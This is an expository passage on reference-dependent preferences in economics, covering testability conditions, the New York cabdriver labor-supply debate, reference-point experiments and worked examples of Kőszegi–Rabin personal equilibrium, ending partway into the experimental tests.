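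A reference point in this model only selects a ranking of the options, so one can also ask how many rankings are needed to explain a set of choices. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) study a person who may use a different ranking for each menu. They show that n − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of single choices from the menus formed from n options.

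To see why, take an option b that the person does not choose from the full menu. For each other option a, write down a ranking with a first and b second, which gives n − 1 rankings. If she chooses an option a other than b from a menu, the ranking headed by a explains her choice. If she chooses b, the menu is not the full one, so it lacks some option x, and b is the best available option in the ranking headed by x.

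An explanation with fewer rankings is more informative. As n grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than n − 1 rankings can explain shrinks towards zero. Two rankings are enough to explain the choices of a diner in an example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. He orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs, perhaps because a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a steak. He uses one ranking when frog's legs are on the menu and another when they are not.

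The number of rankings is only a crude guide, however. Explaining the choices of a polite guest who always takes the second-largest apple requires three rankings for eight apples and ten for a thousand, although his habit is easy to describe. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation of the diner's choices is appealing partly because it is simple to say when each ranking applies. A rule for the reference point must likewise specify in simple terms when each ranking applies. For example, in personal equilibrium the reference point must be an option that the person would choose if she expected to choose it. Freeman shows that a refined version of this rule allows some violations of WARP and forbids others.

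### Two conditions for a testable model

Economists usually observe what people buy at various prices rather than what they pick from short menus. Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, ask what economists can learn about reference dependence from such data without assuming a particular formula for utility. They assume only that utility is the sum of consumption utility and gain–loss utility, and that it meets some basic regularity conditions.

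Their first result extends Freeman's point to well-behaved preferences. Suppose coffee costs between $2 and $4 a cup on the days in the data, and cake costs between $3 and $5 a slice. Each day's reference point is whatever the shopper bought that day, and she values goods she gains at their lowest price and goods she loses at their highest. On a day when coffee costs $3 and cake $4, she could give up four coffees for three more slices of cake. She would lose 4 × 4 = 16 and gain 3 × 3 = 9. If she gave up three slices for four coffees, she would lose 3 × 5 = 15 and gain 4 × 2 = 8. She prefers what she bought in both cases, and the same values fit her purchases every day because prices never leave these ranges. This shopper has simple, loss-averse preferences, so assuming loss aversion doesn't make the model testable.

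Knowing the reference points is not enough either. The standard test for purchases is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which extends WARP to chains of comparisons. A shopper who buys bundle A when she could afford bundle B reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. If a chain of such comparisons leads from A to a bundle C, GARP requires that A did not cost less than C when she bought C. The data satisfy GARP exactly when some ordinary utility function can explain them.

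Blow and Crawford prove that if preferences can change freely with the reference point, only a GARP violation among choices with exactly the same reference point can contradict the model. Each reference point can have its own ranking, just as each menu could in the argument about multiple rankings. Expectations seldom repeat exactly, so many datasets would contain no comparisons that could test the model.

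The solution is constant sensitivity. A reference point divides the possible outcomes into gain–loss regimes. A driver with targets for both earnings and hours has four regimes, since he can be above or below each target. Sensitivity is constant if his ranking of outcomes within a regime does not depend on exactly where the targets are. In symbols, take two outcomes q and q* and two reference points r and r*, such that both outcomes are in the same regime under both reference points. Then

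u(q, r) ≥ u(q*, r) exactly when u(q, r*) ≥ u(q*, r*).

Suppose the driver's targets are $200 and nine hours, and he prefers earning $170 in eight hours to earning $150 in seven. Both outcomes are below both targets. They still are if the targets rise to $220 and ten hours, so he must still prefer the longer shift. If the earnings target falls to $140, both outcomes become gains in earnings, and his preference may reverse.

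The straight-line gain–loss function from the mug example has constant sensitivity. Diminishing sensitivity, which prospect theory assumes, is by itself too weak a restriction to make the model testable. A modeller can still get predictions from an exact formula, such as a power function with an exponent of 0.88, but if those predictions fail, the formula may be wrong rather than the idea of reference dependence.

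With predictable reference points and constant sensitivity, the data can contradict the model in several ways. Choices within each regime must satisfy GARP. The gain–loss functions for each good must also be the same in every regime where they apply. Finally, the fitted preferences must rank the person's choice above the options available in other regimes. For example, a driver who stops short of his earnings target could have worked longer and passed it, which would have changed his preferences about further work. The fitted preferences must rank stopping above working past the target.

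Blow and Crawford construct two examples that show how this last requirement limits what the model can explain. In both, a consumer buys each of two bundles when she could have afforded the other, which violates GARP. The bundles are in different regimes, so neither regime contains a violation on its own. The model can explain one example, where preferences shift between regimes in the direction that loss aversion implies, but no choice of utility functions can explain the other.

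### The cabdrivers

The longest dispute about reference points in economic data concerns New York taxi drivers, many of whom choose their own hours. In the standard model, a driver should work longer on days when he earns more per hour, unless the extra income greatly reduces his desire to work. *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997) found the opposite in two of its three samples. Among inexperienced drivers, the average elasticity was about −1, meaning that a 10% rise in hourly earnings went with roughly a 10% fall in hours. Drivers who go home once they have made a fixed amount would show this pattern, so the paper proposed that drivers have a daily income target and dislike falling short of it.

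The economist Henry Farber collected new records of 584 shifts by 21 drivers. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, he argued that a driver's decision whether to stop should depend much more on the hours he has worked than on his income so far. Income predicted stopping at first, but the effect became statistically insignificant once Farber controlled for differences between drivers and other circumstances.

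Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, then tried to estimate the drivers' income targets. He treated each driver's target as hidden, with its own average and random daily variation. This model fitted better than the standard one, but the estimated targets varied so much from day to day that they were of little use for prediction, and most shifts ended before the driver reached his target. Farber concluded that reference dependence was not important here. Blow and Crawford's first result suggests another interpretation. If the data alone cannot determine a hidden target, the estimates may depend as much on the statistical assumptions about targets as on the drivers' behavior.

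Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, reanalysed Farber's data with targets they could calculate in advance. Each driver's income and hours targets were his averages on earlier shifts on the same day of the week. Farber had assumed that a driver's average target was the same all week, although drivers earned more from Thursday to Sunday. Because the averages left out the current shift, a driver's decision could not affect the target that was supposed to explain it. Crawford and Meng had to drop 3,124 of the 13,461 trips because some shifts, such as a driver's first Monday, had no earlier shifts on the same day of the week to average.

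They then divided shifts by whether the driver earned more or less than expected in the first hour. In the standard model, a good first hour should barely affect when he stops, as long as it does not predict the rest of the day. In the reference-dependent model, a good first hour makes him likely to reach his income target before his hours target, and a bad one makes him likely to reach his hours target first.

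After a good first hour, an additional hour of work raised the chance of stopping after a trip by 2.8 percentage points, compared with only 0.5 points after a bad first hour. Income had a statistically significant effect only after a bad first hour. Crawford and Meng take this as strong evidence that drivers tend to stop at the second target they reach. The result for hours supports them, but the result for income is weaker than the difference in significance suggests. An extra $100 raised the chance of stopping by 3.5 points after a good first hour and 3.7 points after a bad one, so the estimates differ mainly in precision. The pattern also appears only when the analysis controls for the driver, time, place and weather.

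Farber returned to the question with records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, he reports that drivers tended to work more when they could earn more, whether or not the increase was expected. Only about an eighth of the variation in daily wages was unexpected, so expectations-based targets could have only a limited effect on how much drivers worked.

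### Scoring the models driver by driver

Averages can hide differences between drivers, so Blow and Crawford tested each of Farber's 21 drivers separately. Like Crawford and Meng, they used each driver's average hours and earnings on other shifts as targets, but they dropped most of the earlier assumptions about the form of utility.

Only seven of the drivers satisfied WARP, which is equivalent to GARP when there are just two goods, here earnings and leisure. But the violations were small by a standard index. Shrinking the drivers' budgets by less than 2% in the comparisons would remove all the violations.

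A reference-dependent model is more flexible than the standard one, so it should fit more data even if it is wrong. To allow for this, Blow and Crawford used a measure of predictive success that goes back to the economist Reinhard Selten:

score = proximity − area.

Proximity is 1 if the model fits a driver's choices exactly, and falls towards 0 as the choices get further from the nearest set that would fit. The area is the probability that random choices from the same budgets would fit exactly. A score near 1 means the model rules out almost all possible choices and the driver's choices are among the few it allows. A score near 0 means the model fits the driver's choices no better than it would fit random ones.

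| Driver | Shifts | Standard model | Model with expected hours and earnings as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 − 0.495 = 0.505 | 1 − 0.657 = 0.343 |
| 9 | 19 | 1 − 0.013 = 0.987 | 1 − 0.088 = 0.912 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.257 − 0.069 = 0.188 | 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 |

Both models fit driver 3 perfectly, but with only six shifts, about half of all random datasets would fit the standard model. The standard model's fit to driver 9 is more meaningful, since random choices would satisfy the model only 1.3% of the time. Driver 12 violates the standard model but fits the reference-dependent one, and the better fit easily outweighs the penalty for flexibility.

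Across all 21 drivers, the reference-dependent model scored higher for six (29%), the standard model for eight (38%), and the two tied for seven (33%). The ties are uninformative. Those seven drivers had the most shifts, and the computer found no random datasets that satisfied either model, so Blow and Crawford gave both models a score of zero. Another six drivers had ten shifts or fewer. Among the remaining eight, the reference-dependent model scored higher for five and the standard model for three.

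Even the five wins need some caution. Driver 7's choices come within 0.1% of satisfying WARP on the budget index, yet his proximity to the standard model is 0. This suggests that the zero partly reflects the difficulty of finding datasets that fit. Across all drivers, the average difference between the models was 0.029 in favour of reference dependence, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.58).

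The results for individual drivers also depend heavily on the rule for the targets. Blow and Crawford tried setting the targets to the hours and earnings of the driver's previous shift. Driver 12's score fell from 0.714 to −0.088, while driver 8's rose from 0.145 to 1. Under this rule, the reference-dependent model scored higher than the standard one for only four of the 21 drivers. Some drivers may compare today with their previous shift and others with an average day, but choosing the better rule for each driver after seeing the scores would restore part of the freedom that makes the model untestable.

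### Which reference points people use

Drivers' records contain little evidence of what the drivers compared their earnings with. An experimenter can instead design choices for which different rules give different reference points. *Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2017) reports such an experiment with 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova. Each made 70 choices between two gambles and had a one-in-three chance of playing out one of those choices for real. Those who played won 330 lei on average, more than half the average weekly salary.

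They compared six rules. Suppose one gamble pays 100 or nothing with equal probability, and the other pays 75 with a 25% chance and 25 otherwise. The table gives the reference point under each rule and the estimated share of participants who used that rule.

| Rule | Reference point in the example | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 30% |
| Security level: the most she can be sure of getting | 25 | 30% |
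| The gamble itself | every payoff of the gamble, weighted by its probability | 20% |
| The smaller of the two top prizes | 75 | 10% |
| Expected value of the gamble | 50 for the first, 37.5 for the second | 6% |
| The single most likely payoff | 25 | 1% |

The choice of rule can reverse a prediction. Suppose someone has a λ of 2.5 and linear gain–loss utility, ignoring consumption utility. If she measures from the status quo, the first gamble is worth 50 and the second 37.5, so she takes the first. If she measures from the security level of 25, winning 100 is a gain of 75 and winning nothing is a loss of 25, so the first gamble is worth 0.5 × 75 − 2.5 × 0.5 × 25 = 6.25. The second gamble either matches the reference point or beats it by 50, so it is worth 0.25 × 50 = 12.5, and she takes the second.

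Baillon and colleagues estimated each person's λ, utility curvature and treatment of probabilities together with the rule, using one general formula for all six rules so that only the reference point differed. They could assign 107 of the 139 participants to a rule with a probability of at least 50%, and about 70% of these used the status quo or the security level. When they predicted the answers to each question from those to the other 69, they were right about 70% of the time. This is about as good as could be hoped, since participants who saw the same question twice gave the same answer only 68.7% of the time.

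The 20% who used the gamble itself fit Kőszegi and Rabin's idea that expectations set the reference point, but the figure is not a direct test of their theory. Kőszegi and Rabin intended this version for decisions that people make long before they learn the outcome, such as buying insurance. Baillon and colleagues did not test the version in which the reference point is the option the person prefers, because their method could not estimate it. When they assumed that people who measure from the gamble itself or its expected value take probabilities at face value, the share for the gamble itself fell from 20% to 10%, and the share for the security level rose to 44%. The status quo and the security level together accounted for 60% to 75% of participants in every version of the analysis that gave stable estimates.

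Marathon finishing times bunch just ahead of round numbers, which suggests that runners measure themselves against targets like four hours. Baillon and colleagues left such goals out of the comparison because they cannot be inferred from payoffs and probabilities. A researcher would have to ask people what they were aiming for. People may have few goals in an unfamiliar experiment anyway, so its results are a poor guide to how often goals matter at work or in sport.

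The experiment also shows how much a measured λ depends on the reference point. Participants who used the security level had a median λ of 2.24, while those who used the smaller top prize had a median of 0.50. An experimenter who assumed that everyone used the status quo would have misdescribed most participants, because every payoff was positive and no one measuring from the status quo would have faced a loss.

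### A checklist for declaring the rule

Before looking at the choices, a modeller should write down the following:

1. A formula for the reference point that uses only information available before the choice. An average of a driver's other shifts must leave out the shift it is supposed to explain, and if the aim is prediction, it must leave out later shifts as well.
2. Which outcomes have a reference point. A driver may have a target for hours, earnings or both, and these versions make different predictions.
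3. When the reference point changes, for instance after every shift or only after a month of better earnings.
4. Whether sensitivity is constant. If not, the modeller needs an exact formula for gain–loss utility, or enough choices with identical reference points to test.
5. Whether everyone uses the same rule. If people may differ, some of their choices should serve to assign each person a rule and others to test the assignment.
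6. The main rival rules, and choices that can distinguish them. If the worst outcome of both gambles in every pair is winning nothing, the status quo and the security level are both zero, and no answer can tell them apart.
7. How often random choices would fit the model, calculated separately for each person. Six shifts that half of all random datasets would match say little about a driver.
8. What result would count against the rule, and how many other rules the modeller plans to try. Blow and Crawford considered 18 kinds of reference-point model, and with that many candidates, one may fit a given driver well by luck.

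## Solving the Kőszegi–Rabin model, where expectations are the reference point

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, people measure outcomes against what they recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000 feels a loss, even if $50,000 is more than she has ever earned. The rule is awkward to apply because it is circular. A person's expectations depend on what she expects to choose, and her choice depends on the gains and losses that those expectations create. Kőszegi and Rabin resolve this by assuming that she predicts her own choice correctly. A modeller who knows her menu, her consumption utility and the gain–loss parameters η and λ can then calculate the reference point.

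### Comparing a lottery with an expected lottery

People are often unsure what they will get, so the reference point may itself be a lottery. Suppose a person expected lottery G, which pays yⱼ with probability gⱼ, and now faces lottery F, which pays xᵢ with probability fᵢ. Kőszegi and Rabin compare every outcome she could get with every outcome she expected might happen, and weight each comparison by its probability:

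U(F|G) = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ u(xᵢ|yⱼ).

Here u is the sum of consumption utility and gain–loss utility, as in the mug example. In the calculations below, a dollar has a consumption utility of 1, η is 1 and λ is 3, so a dollar gained raises u by 2 and a dollar lost lowers it by 4.

Someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50 has mixed feelings. She is $50 better off than in one case she had imagined and $50 worse off than in the other, so her utility is

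50 + (0.5 × 50) − (0.5 × 3 × 50) = 0.

Even a lottery that she fully expected exposes her to gains and losses, because she compares whatever she draws with what she could have drawn. For any two of its outcomes, she is as likely to get the better one while thinking of the worse as the reverse, and the loss weighs more than the gain. With constant sensitivity, this gives a useful shortcut:

U(F|F) = average consumption utility − η(λ − 1) × Σ fᵢ fⱼ × (gap between outcomes i and j),

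where the sum counts each pair of outcomes once. An even chance of $0 or $100 is worth 50 − 2 × 0.25 × 100 = 0 to someone who expected it. A sure outcome has no gaps, so it is worth just its consumption utility.

The Kőszegi–Rabin model assumes that people compare each outcome with every possible outcome of the reference lottery, and this assumption affects its predictions. In a related model by Robert Sugden, people compare each outcome only with what the reference lottery would have paid in the same state of the world. Under Sugden's model, someone who expected to bet on heads and does so feels no loss when the coin lands on tails.

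### Personal equilibrium and how to find it

If the person knows her menu in advance, there are three ways to determine what she expects and chooses.

- An option F is a personal equilibrium (PE) if U(F|F) is at least as high as U(F′|F) for every other option F′ on the menu. If she expects F, she is willing to go through with it.
- A preferred personal equilibrium (PPE) is a PE with the highest U(F|F). Kőszegi and Rabin reason that a person can make any plan she will actually carry out, so she will make the best one.
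- A choice-acclimating personal equilibrium (CPE) is the option with the highest U(F|F) on the whole menu, whether or not it is a PE. It applies when she commits herself so early that her expectations have adjusted to her choice by the time the outcome arrives.

Often she does not know the menu in advance, for instance because she hasn't seen the price. The full procedure allows for this:

1. Decide in which dimensions she counts gains and losses separately, such as shoes and money, and write down the consumption utility, η and λ.
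2. List the menus she thought she might face, with their probabilities.
3. List her possible plans. A plan names one option for each menu, and combining these options with the menu probabilities gives an expected lottery G.
4. For each plan, calculate the utility against G of every option in every menu.
5. Discard a plan if, on some menu, she would prefer an option other than the planned one. The remaining plans are the personal equilibria.
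6. Calculate U(G|G) for each remaining plan. The highest value gives the PPE.

For one known menu of n options, this requires computing n² utilities. Finding the menu's CPE requires only the n values of U(F|F).

Some reference-dependent preferences have no PE. A person who wants coffee whenever she expects tea, and tea whenever she expects coffee, cannot correctly predict either choice. Freeman notes that a PE can be proved to exist for the utility functions economists use in applications. The proof is harder in financial markets with several trading periods. Carassus and Rásonyi (2025), in *On the existence of personal equilibria*, proved existence there for investors who compare their wealth with an independent copy of their own portfolio. Their proof requires a smooth gain–loss function, so it does not yet cover the usual function, which has a kink at zero. Even in their setting, nobody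 knows whether the PPE is unique.

### Three lotteries

Freeman (2013), in *Revealed Preference Foundations of Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence*, applies the procedure to a character called Loss-averse Larry, in an example that Rabin suggested. Larry chooses among three lotteries:

- p pays $1,000 for certain.
- q pays $0 or $2,900 with equal probability, for an average of $1,450.
- r pays $0 with probability 0.5, $2,000 with probability 0.25 and $4,100 with probability 0.25, for an average of $1,525.

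Suppose Larry expects p. If he takes q instead, he has an even chance of losing 1,000 and an even chance of gaining 1,900, so

U(q|p) = 1,450 − (0.5 × 3 × 1,000) + (0.5 × 1,900) = 900.

If he takes r, he has the same even chance of losing 1,000, together with smaller chances of gaining 1,000 or 3,100:

U(r|p) = 1,525 − (0.5 × 3 × 1,000) + (0.25 × 1,000) + (0.25 × 3,100) = 1,050.

The other seven utilities follow in the same way.

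| Larry expects | Utility of p | Utility of q | Utility of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1,000 | 900 | 1,050 |
| q | −1,350 | 0 | −75 |
| r | −1,575 | −450 | −262.50 |

A lottery is an equilibrium of a menu if, in the row where it is expected, it has the highest utility among the available lotteries. With only p and q on the menu, both are equilibria, because p has the higher utility in the first row (1,000 against 900) and q has the higher utility in the second (0 against −1,350). The PPE is p, because p has a utility of 1,000 when it is expected, while q has a utility of 0 when it is expected.

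Once r is added, Larry can no longer expect p, because if he did, he would switch to r, which is worth 1,050. He could expect q or r, and q is better, so he chooses q. Adding r moves him from p to q, even though he doesn't choose r.

| Menu | PE | PPE | CPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p, q} | p and q | p | p |
| {q, r} | q and r | q | q |
| {p, r} | r | r | p |
| {p, q, r} | q and r | q | p |

Larry's PPE choices violate WARP, and his pairwise choices form a cycle, with p chosen over q, q over r, and r over p. The cycle arises because r's appeal depends on what he expects. If he expects a sure $1,000, r is attractive because it has the same chance of a loss as q and larger gains on average. But if he expects r itself, its widely spread payoffs cause a great deal of disappointment. Larry would like to expect p and get it, which would give him a utility of 1,000. With r available he would not follow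 through, and he ends up with a utility of 0, so he would pay to have r taken off the menu.

These choices still come from a regular function, because Larry's consumption utility, η and λ are the same for all four menus and, together with the PPE rule, determine what he takes from each. PE alone gives a set of possible choices for each context. From the menu of p and q, for example, it allows either choice, depending on which one Larry expected. *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (2010), which develops the concept for a wider range of emotions about the future, describes this as a tendency to self-fulfilling expectations. A modeller who uses PE must observe the expectation or accept a vaguer prediction. PPE usually selects one option, but it assumes that people choose the best expectation they will follow through on.

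### Deciding early and deciding late

Kőszegi and Rabin introduced CPE in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007) to describe decisions people make long before they learn the outcome. They also renamed PE "unacclimating personal equilibrium", because with PE expectations have no time to adjust to the choice. In their main example, a person has an even chance of losing $100 and can buy full insurance. With the parameters used for Larry, the most she will pay depends on what she expected and when she has to decide.

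| Situation | Highest premium |
|---|---|
| She expected no risk, and both the risk and the insurance come as a surprise | $50 |
| She expected the risk, but not the offer of insurance | $50 |
| She expected both, and decides just before the outcome (PPE) | $66.67 |
| She expected both, and commits herself long before the outcome (CPE) | $100 |

The expected loss is $50, so in the first two situations she will pay only a fair price. Diminishing sensitivity would lower the figure in the first situation, because the premium would then be a painful sure loss. If she planned to pay the premium x, however, it is not a loss at all, and her utility is −x. Going without insurance would then expose her to a loss of 100 − x or a gain of x, with equal probability, for a total utility of

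−50 − (0.5 × 3 × (100 − x)) + 0.5x = −200 + 2x.

She carries out her plan to insure as long as −x is at least −200 + 2x, so x can be at most $66.67.

At a premium of $80, PPE and CPE give different answers. Being insured and expecting it is worth −80, and being uninsured and expecting it is worth −100, so she would commit to the insurance if she could. If she decides at the last minute, she knows she will keep the $80 and bear the risk, so she expects the risk and is worse off. Kőszegi and Rabin think CPE suits most insurance, where months may pass between the purchase and a claim, and PPE suits cases like insurance on rented skis. Their theory does not specify how quickly expectations adjust, so for delays of a few days or weeks the modeller has to judge which to use.

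CPE can also predict implausible caution. If the chance of losing $100 is 90%, going uninsured is worth −90 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = −108, so she would pay $105 to avoid a loss that could never exceed $100. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, prove that CPE with constant sensitivity and η set to 1 avoids such choices only if λ is between 0 and 2. That is a problem because Brown and colleagues' average estimate is about 2.91 on this model's scale. Kőszegi and Rabin defend the prediction as an extreme form of something real. A prisoner, for example, may find staying in prison harder to bear with a small chance of release than with none.

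Masatlioglu and Raymond also show that, when λ is within these limits, CPE is exactly the overlap of two older theories of risk. One is rank-dependent utility, in which people have no reference point but give too much or too little weight to the probabilities of the better outcomes. If λ is 2, for instance, a chance p of winning a prize and otherwise getting nothing is worth p² times the prize, so she treats a 50% chance as if it were 25%. We cannot tell from her choices between lotteries whether she dreads disappointment or is pessimistic about the odds. This may not matter to someone who thinks of preferences as dispositions, since both mechanisms lead to the same choices between lotteries, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to change her behaviour by changing her expectations.

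Masatlioglu and Raymond find that CPE with constant sensitivity also has a problem with large stakes, since it is open to much the same criticism that Rabin made of expected utility. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by letting the degree of loss aversion depend on the range of the stakes. In its model, the reference point comes directly from maximising a preference, so there is no equilibrium to solve for. The paper still describes Kőszegi and Rabin's model as the most prominent one to explain where the reference point comes from.

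### What the model rules out

Most of these calculations assume a particular formula for utility. Freeman instead asks what PPE implies when the modeller sees which options people choose from which menus, but not their utility or expectations. He concludes that PPE is equivalent to a two-stage shortlist. The person first removes every option that another available option beats on one criterion, then uses a second criterion to choose from what remains. Manzini and Mariotti (2005) had already studied such procedures in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, calling them the "rational shortlist method".

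For PPE, the criteria are:

- Remove x if the menu contains some y with U(y|x) > U(x|x), since she would not go through with x.
- From the options that remain, take the one with the highest U(x|x).

Larry's nine utilities reduce to two facts. Under the first criterion, r removes p and nothing else is removed, and the second criterion ranks p above q and q above r. All four of his choices follow from these facts. An option can remove another even if Larry doesn't choose it. When he chooses from all three options, r removes p from the shortlist, and he then picks q over r.

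The equivalence holds as long as the second criterion is a complete and transitive ranking. Freeman shows that choices fit such a procedure, and therefore PPE, exactly when they satisfy three conditions, which together are weaker than WARP.

*Expansion* means that if a person chooses x from each of two menus, she also chooses it from the menu that combines them. If she expects x and would not prefer anything on either menu to it, she would not prefer anything on the combined menu to it either.

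Suppose she chooses x over y when only those two are available, and also chooses x from some large menu. Under *Weak WARP*, she then does not choose y from any menu that contains both x and y and whose options all appear on the large menu. Her choice from the large menu shows that none of its options removes x, and y could be chosen from the smaller menu only if one of them did.

*Restricted Transitivity.* Suppose she chooses x from the pair of x and y, but chooses y from some larger menu. Her choice from the larger menu shows that she could have expected y, so in the pair she must have preferred to expect x. Preferences revealed this way must not form a cycle. If a chain of these preferences leads from x through other options to z, and she chooses x from some menu that includes z, she must be willing to choose x from the pair of x and z.

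With three options and no ties, these conditions allow 12 of the 24 possible patterns of choice. Six follow a ranking. In the other six, the choices from pairs form a cycle, as Larry's do, and the chooser may take any of the three options from the full menu. PPE excludes every pattern in which the choices from pairs form a ranking but the chooser does not take the top option from the full menu. It therefore rules out the polite guest who takes the second-largest apple, and it cannot produce the decoy effects that marketing researchers have documented.

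A modeller can learn from a WARP violation that PPE permits. Because Larry chooses p over q, but q when r is also available, she can infer that he would rather expect p than q and that r would tempt him away from p, without asking him what he expected. She can infer less from a cycle in pairwise choices alone, because it does not show which of the three choices involved a temptation.

PE and CPE are simpler. A person's choices fit PE exactly when they satisfy Expansion and the condition that an option she is willing to choose from a menu remains choosable from any smaller menu that contains it. Equivalently, she is willing to choose any option that no other available option beats in some complete, possibly intransitive, comparison of pairs. CPE ranks the options by U(F|F), so its choices from menus satisfy WARP, and nobody could distinguish them from ordinary maximisation without looking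 at what the options are.

Looking at the options also helps test PPE. When the options are lotteries, a standard test is the Independence Axiom, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change a person's preference between them. Freeman (2019), in *Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence and Choice Under Risk*, shows that PPE can violate both this axiom and WARP but still restricts choices between lotteries in testable ways.

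### The shoe buyer

All of Larry's odd behaviour depends on risk. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that PPE selects the option with the highest consumption utility if a person knows her menu, all its options are certain, and sensitivity is constant. A sure outcome that she expected involves no gain or loss, so the option with the highest consumption utility is also the best one to expect. She will go through with it, because switching would lower her consumption utility and bring losses that outweigh the gains.

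In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, a shopper values a pair of shoes at, say, $100 and counts shoes and money as separate dimensions. Losses weigh three times as much as gains. If she expected not to buy, buying at price p gives her 100 − p, plus 100 for gaining the shoes, minus 3p for losing the money. The total is 200 − 4p, so she buys only if the price is at most $50. If she expected to buy, going home without the shoes means a loss of 100 and a gain of p, which is worth p − 300. Buying is worth 100 − p, so she buys at any price up to $200. Between $50 and $200, both buying and not buying are personal equilibria. PPE gives a single cutoff instead, and she plans to buy, and does, if the price is below $100.

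This is why the model predicts no endowment effect among people who expect to trade, such as shopkeepers and shoppers with a firm plan to buy. But in the mug experiments, people probably expected to keep whatever the experimenter had given them.

Uncertain prices bring loss aversion back. Suppose the shopper thought there was a probability q that the shoes would be on sale at a low price L, below $50, and that otherwise they would cost far more than she would ever pay. She therefore expected to buy with probability q. At the shop she finds an intermediate price that she had thought almost impossible. Comparing the utilities of buying and not buying shows that she will pay up to

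50 + q(100 + L)/2 dollars.

| Chance of a sale (q) | Sale price (L) | Most she will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $55 |
| 50% | $0 | $75 |
| 90% | $0 | $95 |
| 100% | $10 | $105 |
| 100% | $40 | $120 |

In the first three rows, only the chance of getting the shoes changes. The more confident she was of getting them, the more leaving without them feels like a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect. In the last two rows, she was certain of getting the shoes, and only the price she expected changes. A high price is more painful to someone who expected to pay $10 than to someone who expected to pay $40. Because of this comparison effect, lowering the price she expects can reduce what she is willing to pay.

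A salesman who promises a low price and then raises it is relying on the attachment effect, but the comparison effect works against him. We can use the formula to calculate which effect is stronger in a given case. For example, if a promise raises q from 50% to 100% and lowers L from $40 to $10, the most the buyer will pay rises from $85 to $105.

Kőszegi and Rabin apply the same reasoning to taxi drivers. A driver might dislike an afternoon's work as much as she likes $60. She expected to make $100 in the morning, and thought the afternoon was equally likely to be busy enough to work or too quiet to bother. If she makes $100 and the afternoon unexpectedly turns out middling, she will keep working for $60 or more. If she made only $70 in the morning, she will keep working for $50, because part of the afternoon's earnings makes up for a loss. But if she had known in advance that the morning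 would bring only $70, she would again want $60. A low morning income reduces the amount she will work for only when it is a surprise, and a model with a fixed income target would miss this.

### Which beliefs belong in the context

The shopper's menu is to buy at the posted price or not to buy. To predict her choice, a modeller also needs to know which prices she thought possible and how likely she thought each one was. These beliefs are part of the context, even though they may be about menus she never faced.

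For Kőszegi and Rabin, the relevant beliefs are those a person held between first focusing on the decision and shortly before the outcome. Suppose two shoppers with identical tastes see the shoes at $80. One has been thinking about them for weeks, expecting an even chance of getting them free with a voucher and otherwise finding them far too expensive. She will pay at most $75, so she leaves without them. The other had never thought about the shoes before seeing them and their price in the window. She was never uncertain about the price, so she buys them, as she would at any price below $100. The model can explain both choices with the same parameters, but only if the modeller can say when each shopper began to think about the shoes. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that this takes judgement, and the modeller has to make that judgement before seeing who bought the shoes.

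*Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin 2009) extends the model to people whose beliefs can change several times before an outcome occurs, and who feel gains and losses when they receive news about the future. In this version, people compare the worst outcomes of the new lottery with the worst of the old, the next worst with the next worst, and so on. Someone whose even chance of $0 or $100 becomes an even chance of $20 or $120 feels a gain of $20. Under the earlier formula, she would also compare the new $20 with the old $100 and feel a loss. The two formulas can therefore give different gains and losses for the same change in beliefs, so a modeller has to say which one she is using.

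The modeller has more discretion in choosing the dimensions of gain and loss. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone who expected to drink six ounces of one brand of premium orange juice and can swap it for eight ounces of another brand that she can barely tell apart from it. If an ounce of either is worth 1 and each brand is a separate dimension, the swap adds 2 in consumption utility and 8 for the gain, but subtracts 3 × 6 = 18 for the loss, so she refuses. If juice is a single dimension, she just gains two ounces, so she accepts. Kőszegi and Rabin recommend using dimensions that people experience as psychologically distinct, which seems right, but we could not identify those dimensions from a list of her choices.

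Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer turned this into an objection. As Freeman reports, they proved that Kőszegi and Rabin's formula for utility adds no restrictions to PE if the modeller is free to infer the dimensions from the choices and the options have no other structure. With the formula, PE can still produce any complete comparison of pairs that it could produce with an arbitrary utility function. A modeller therefore has to fix the dimensions in advance to get predictions from the formula.

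## Testing whether expectations set the reference point

To test the Kőszegi–Rabin model, experimenters tell participants the possible outcomes and their probabilities. They then change what people expect while holding fixed everything that would matter to someone without a reference point. If expectations set the reference point, behaviour should change in a direction that depends on λ. If people measure gains and losses from the status quo, or don't count them at all, behaviour should stay the same. Most of these experiments measure either how much people work or whether they trade one object for another.

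### Working for an uncertain payment

Abeler, Falk and colleagues asked students in Bonn to count the zeros in tables of 150 ones and zeros (*Reference Points and Effort Provision*, 2009; final version 2011). Each correct table added 20 cents to a student's earnings, and she could stop at any time within an hour. Before starting, she picked one of two closed envelopes, which she opened only after she stopped. One envelope held a card that gave her what she had earned, and the other held a card that gave her a fixed sum. The fixed sum was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60.

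In the standard model, the fixed sum is irrelevant. One more table pays 20 cents with a probability of 50%, so it is worth 10 cents whatever the other card says. In the Kőszegi–Rabin model, if expectations adjust to the choice (CPE), one more table is worth

10 + 5η(λ − 1) cents while her earnings are below the fixed sum, and

10 − 5η(λ − 1) cents once they are above it.

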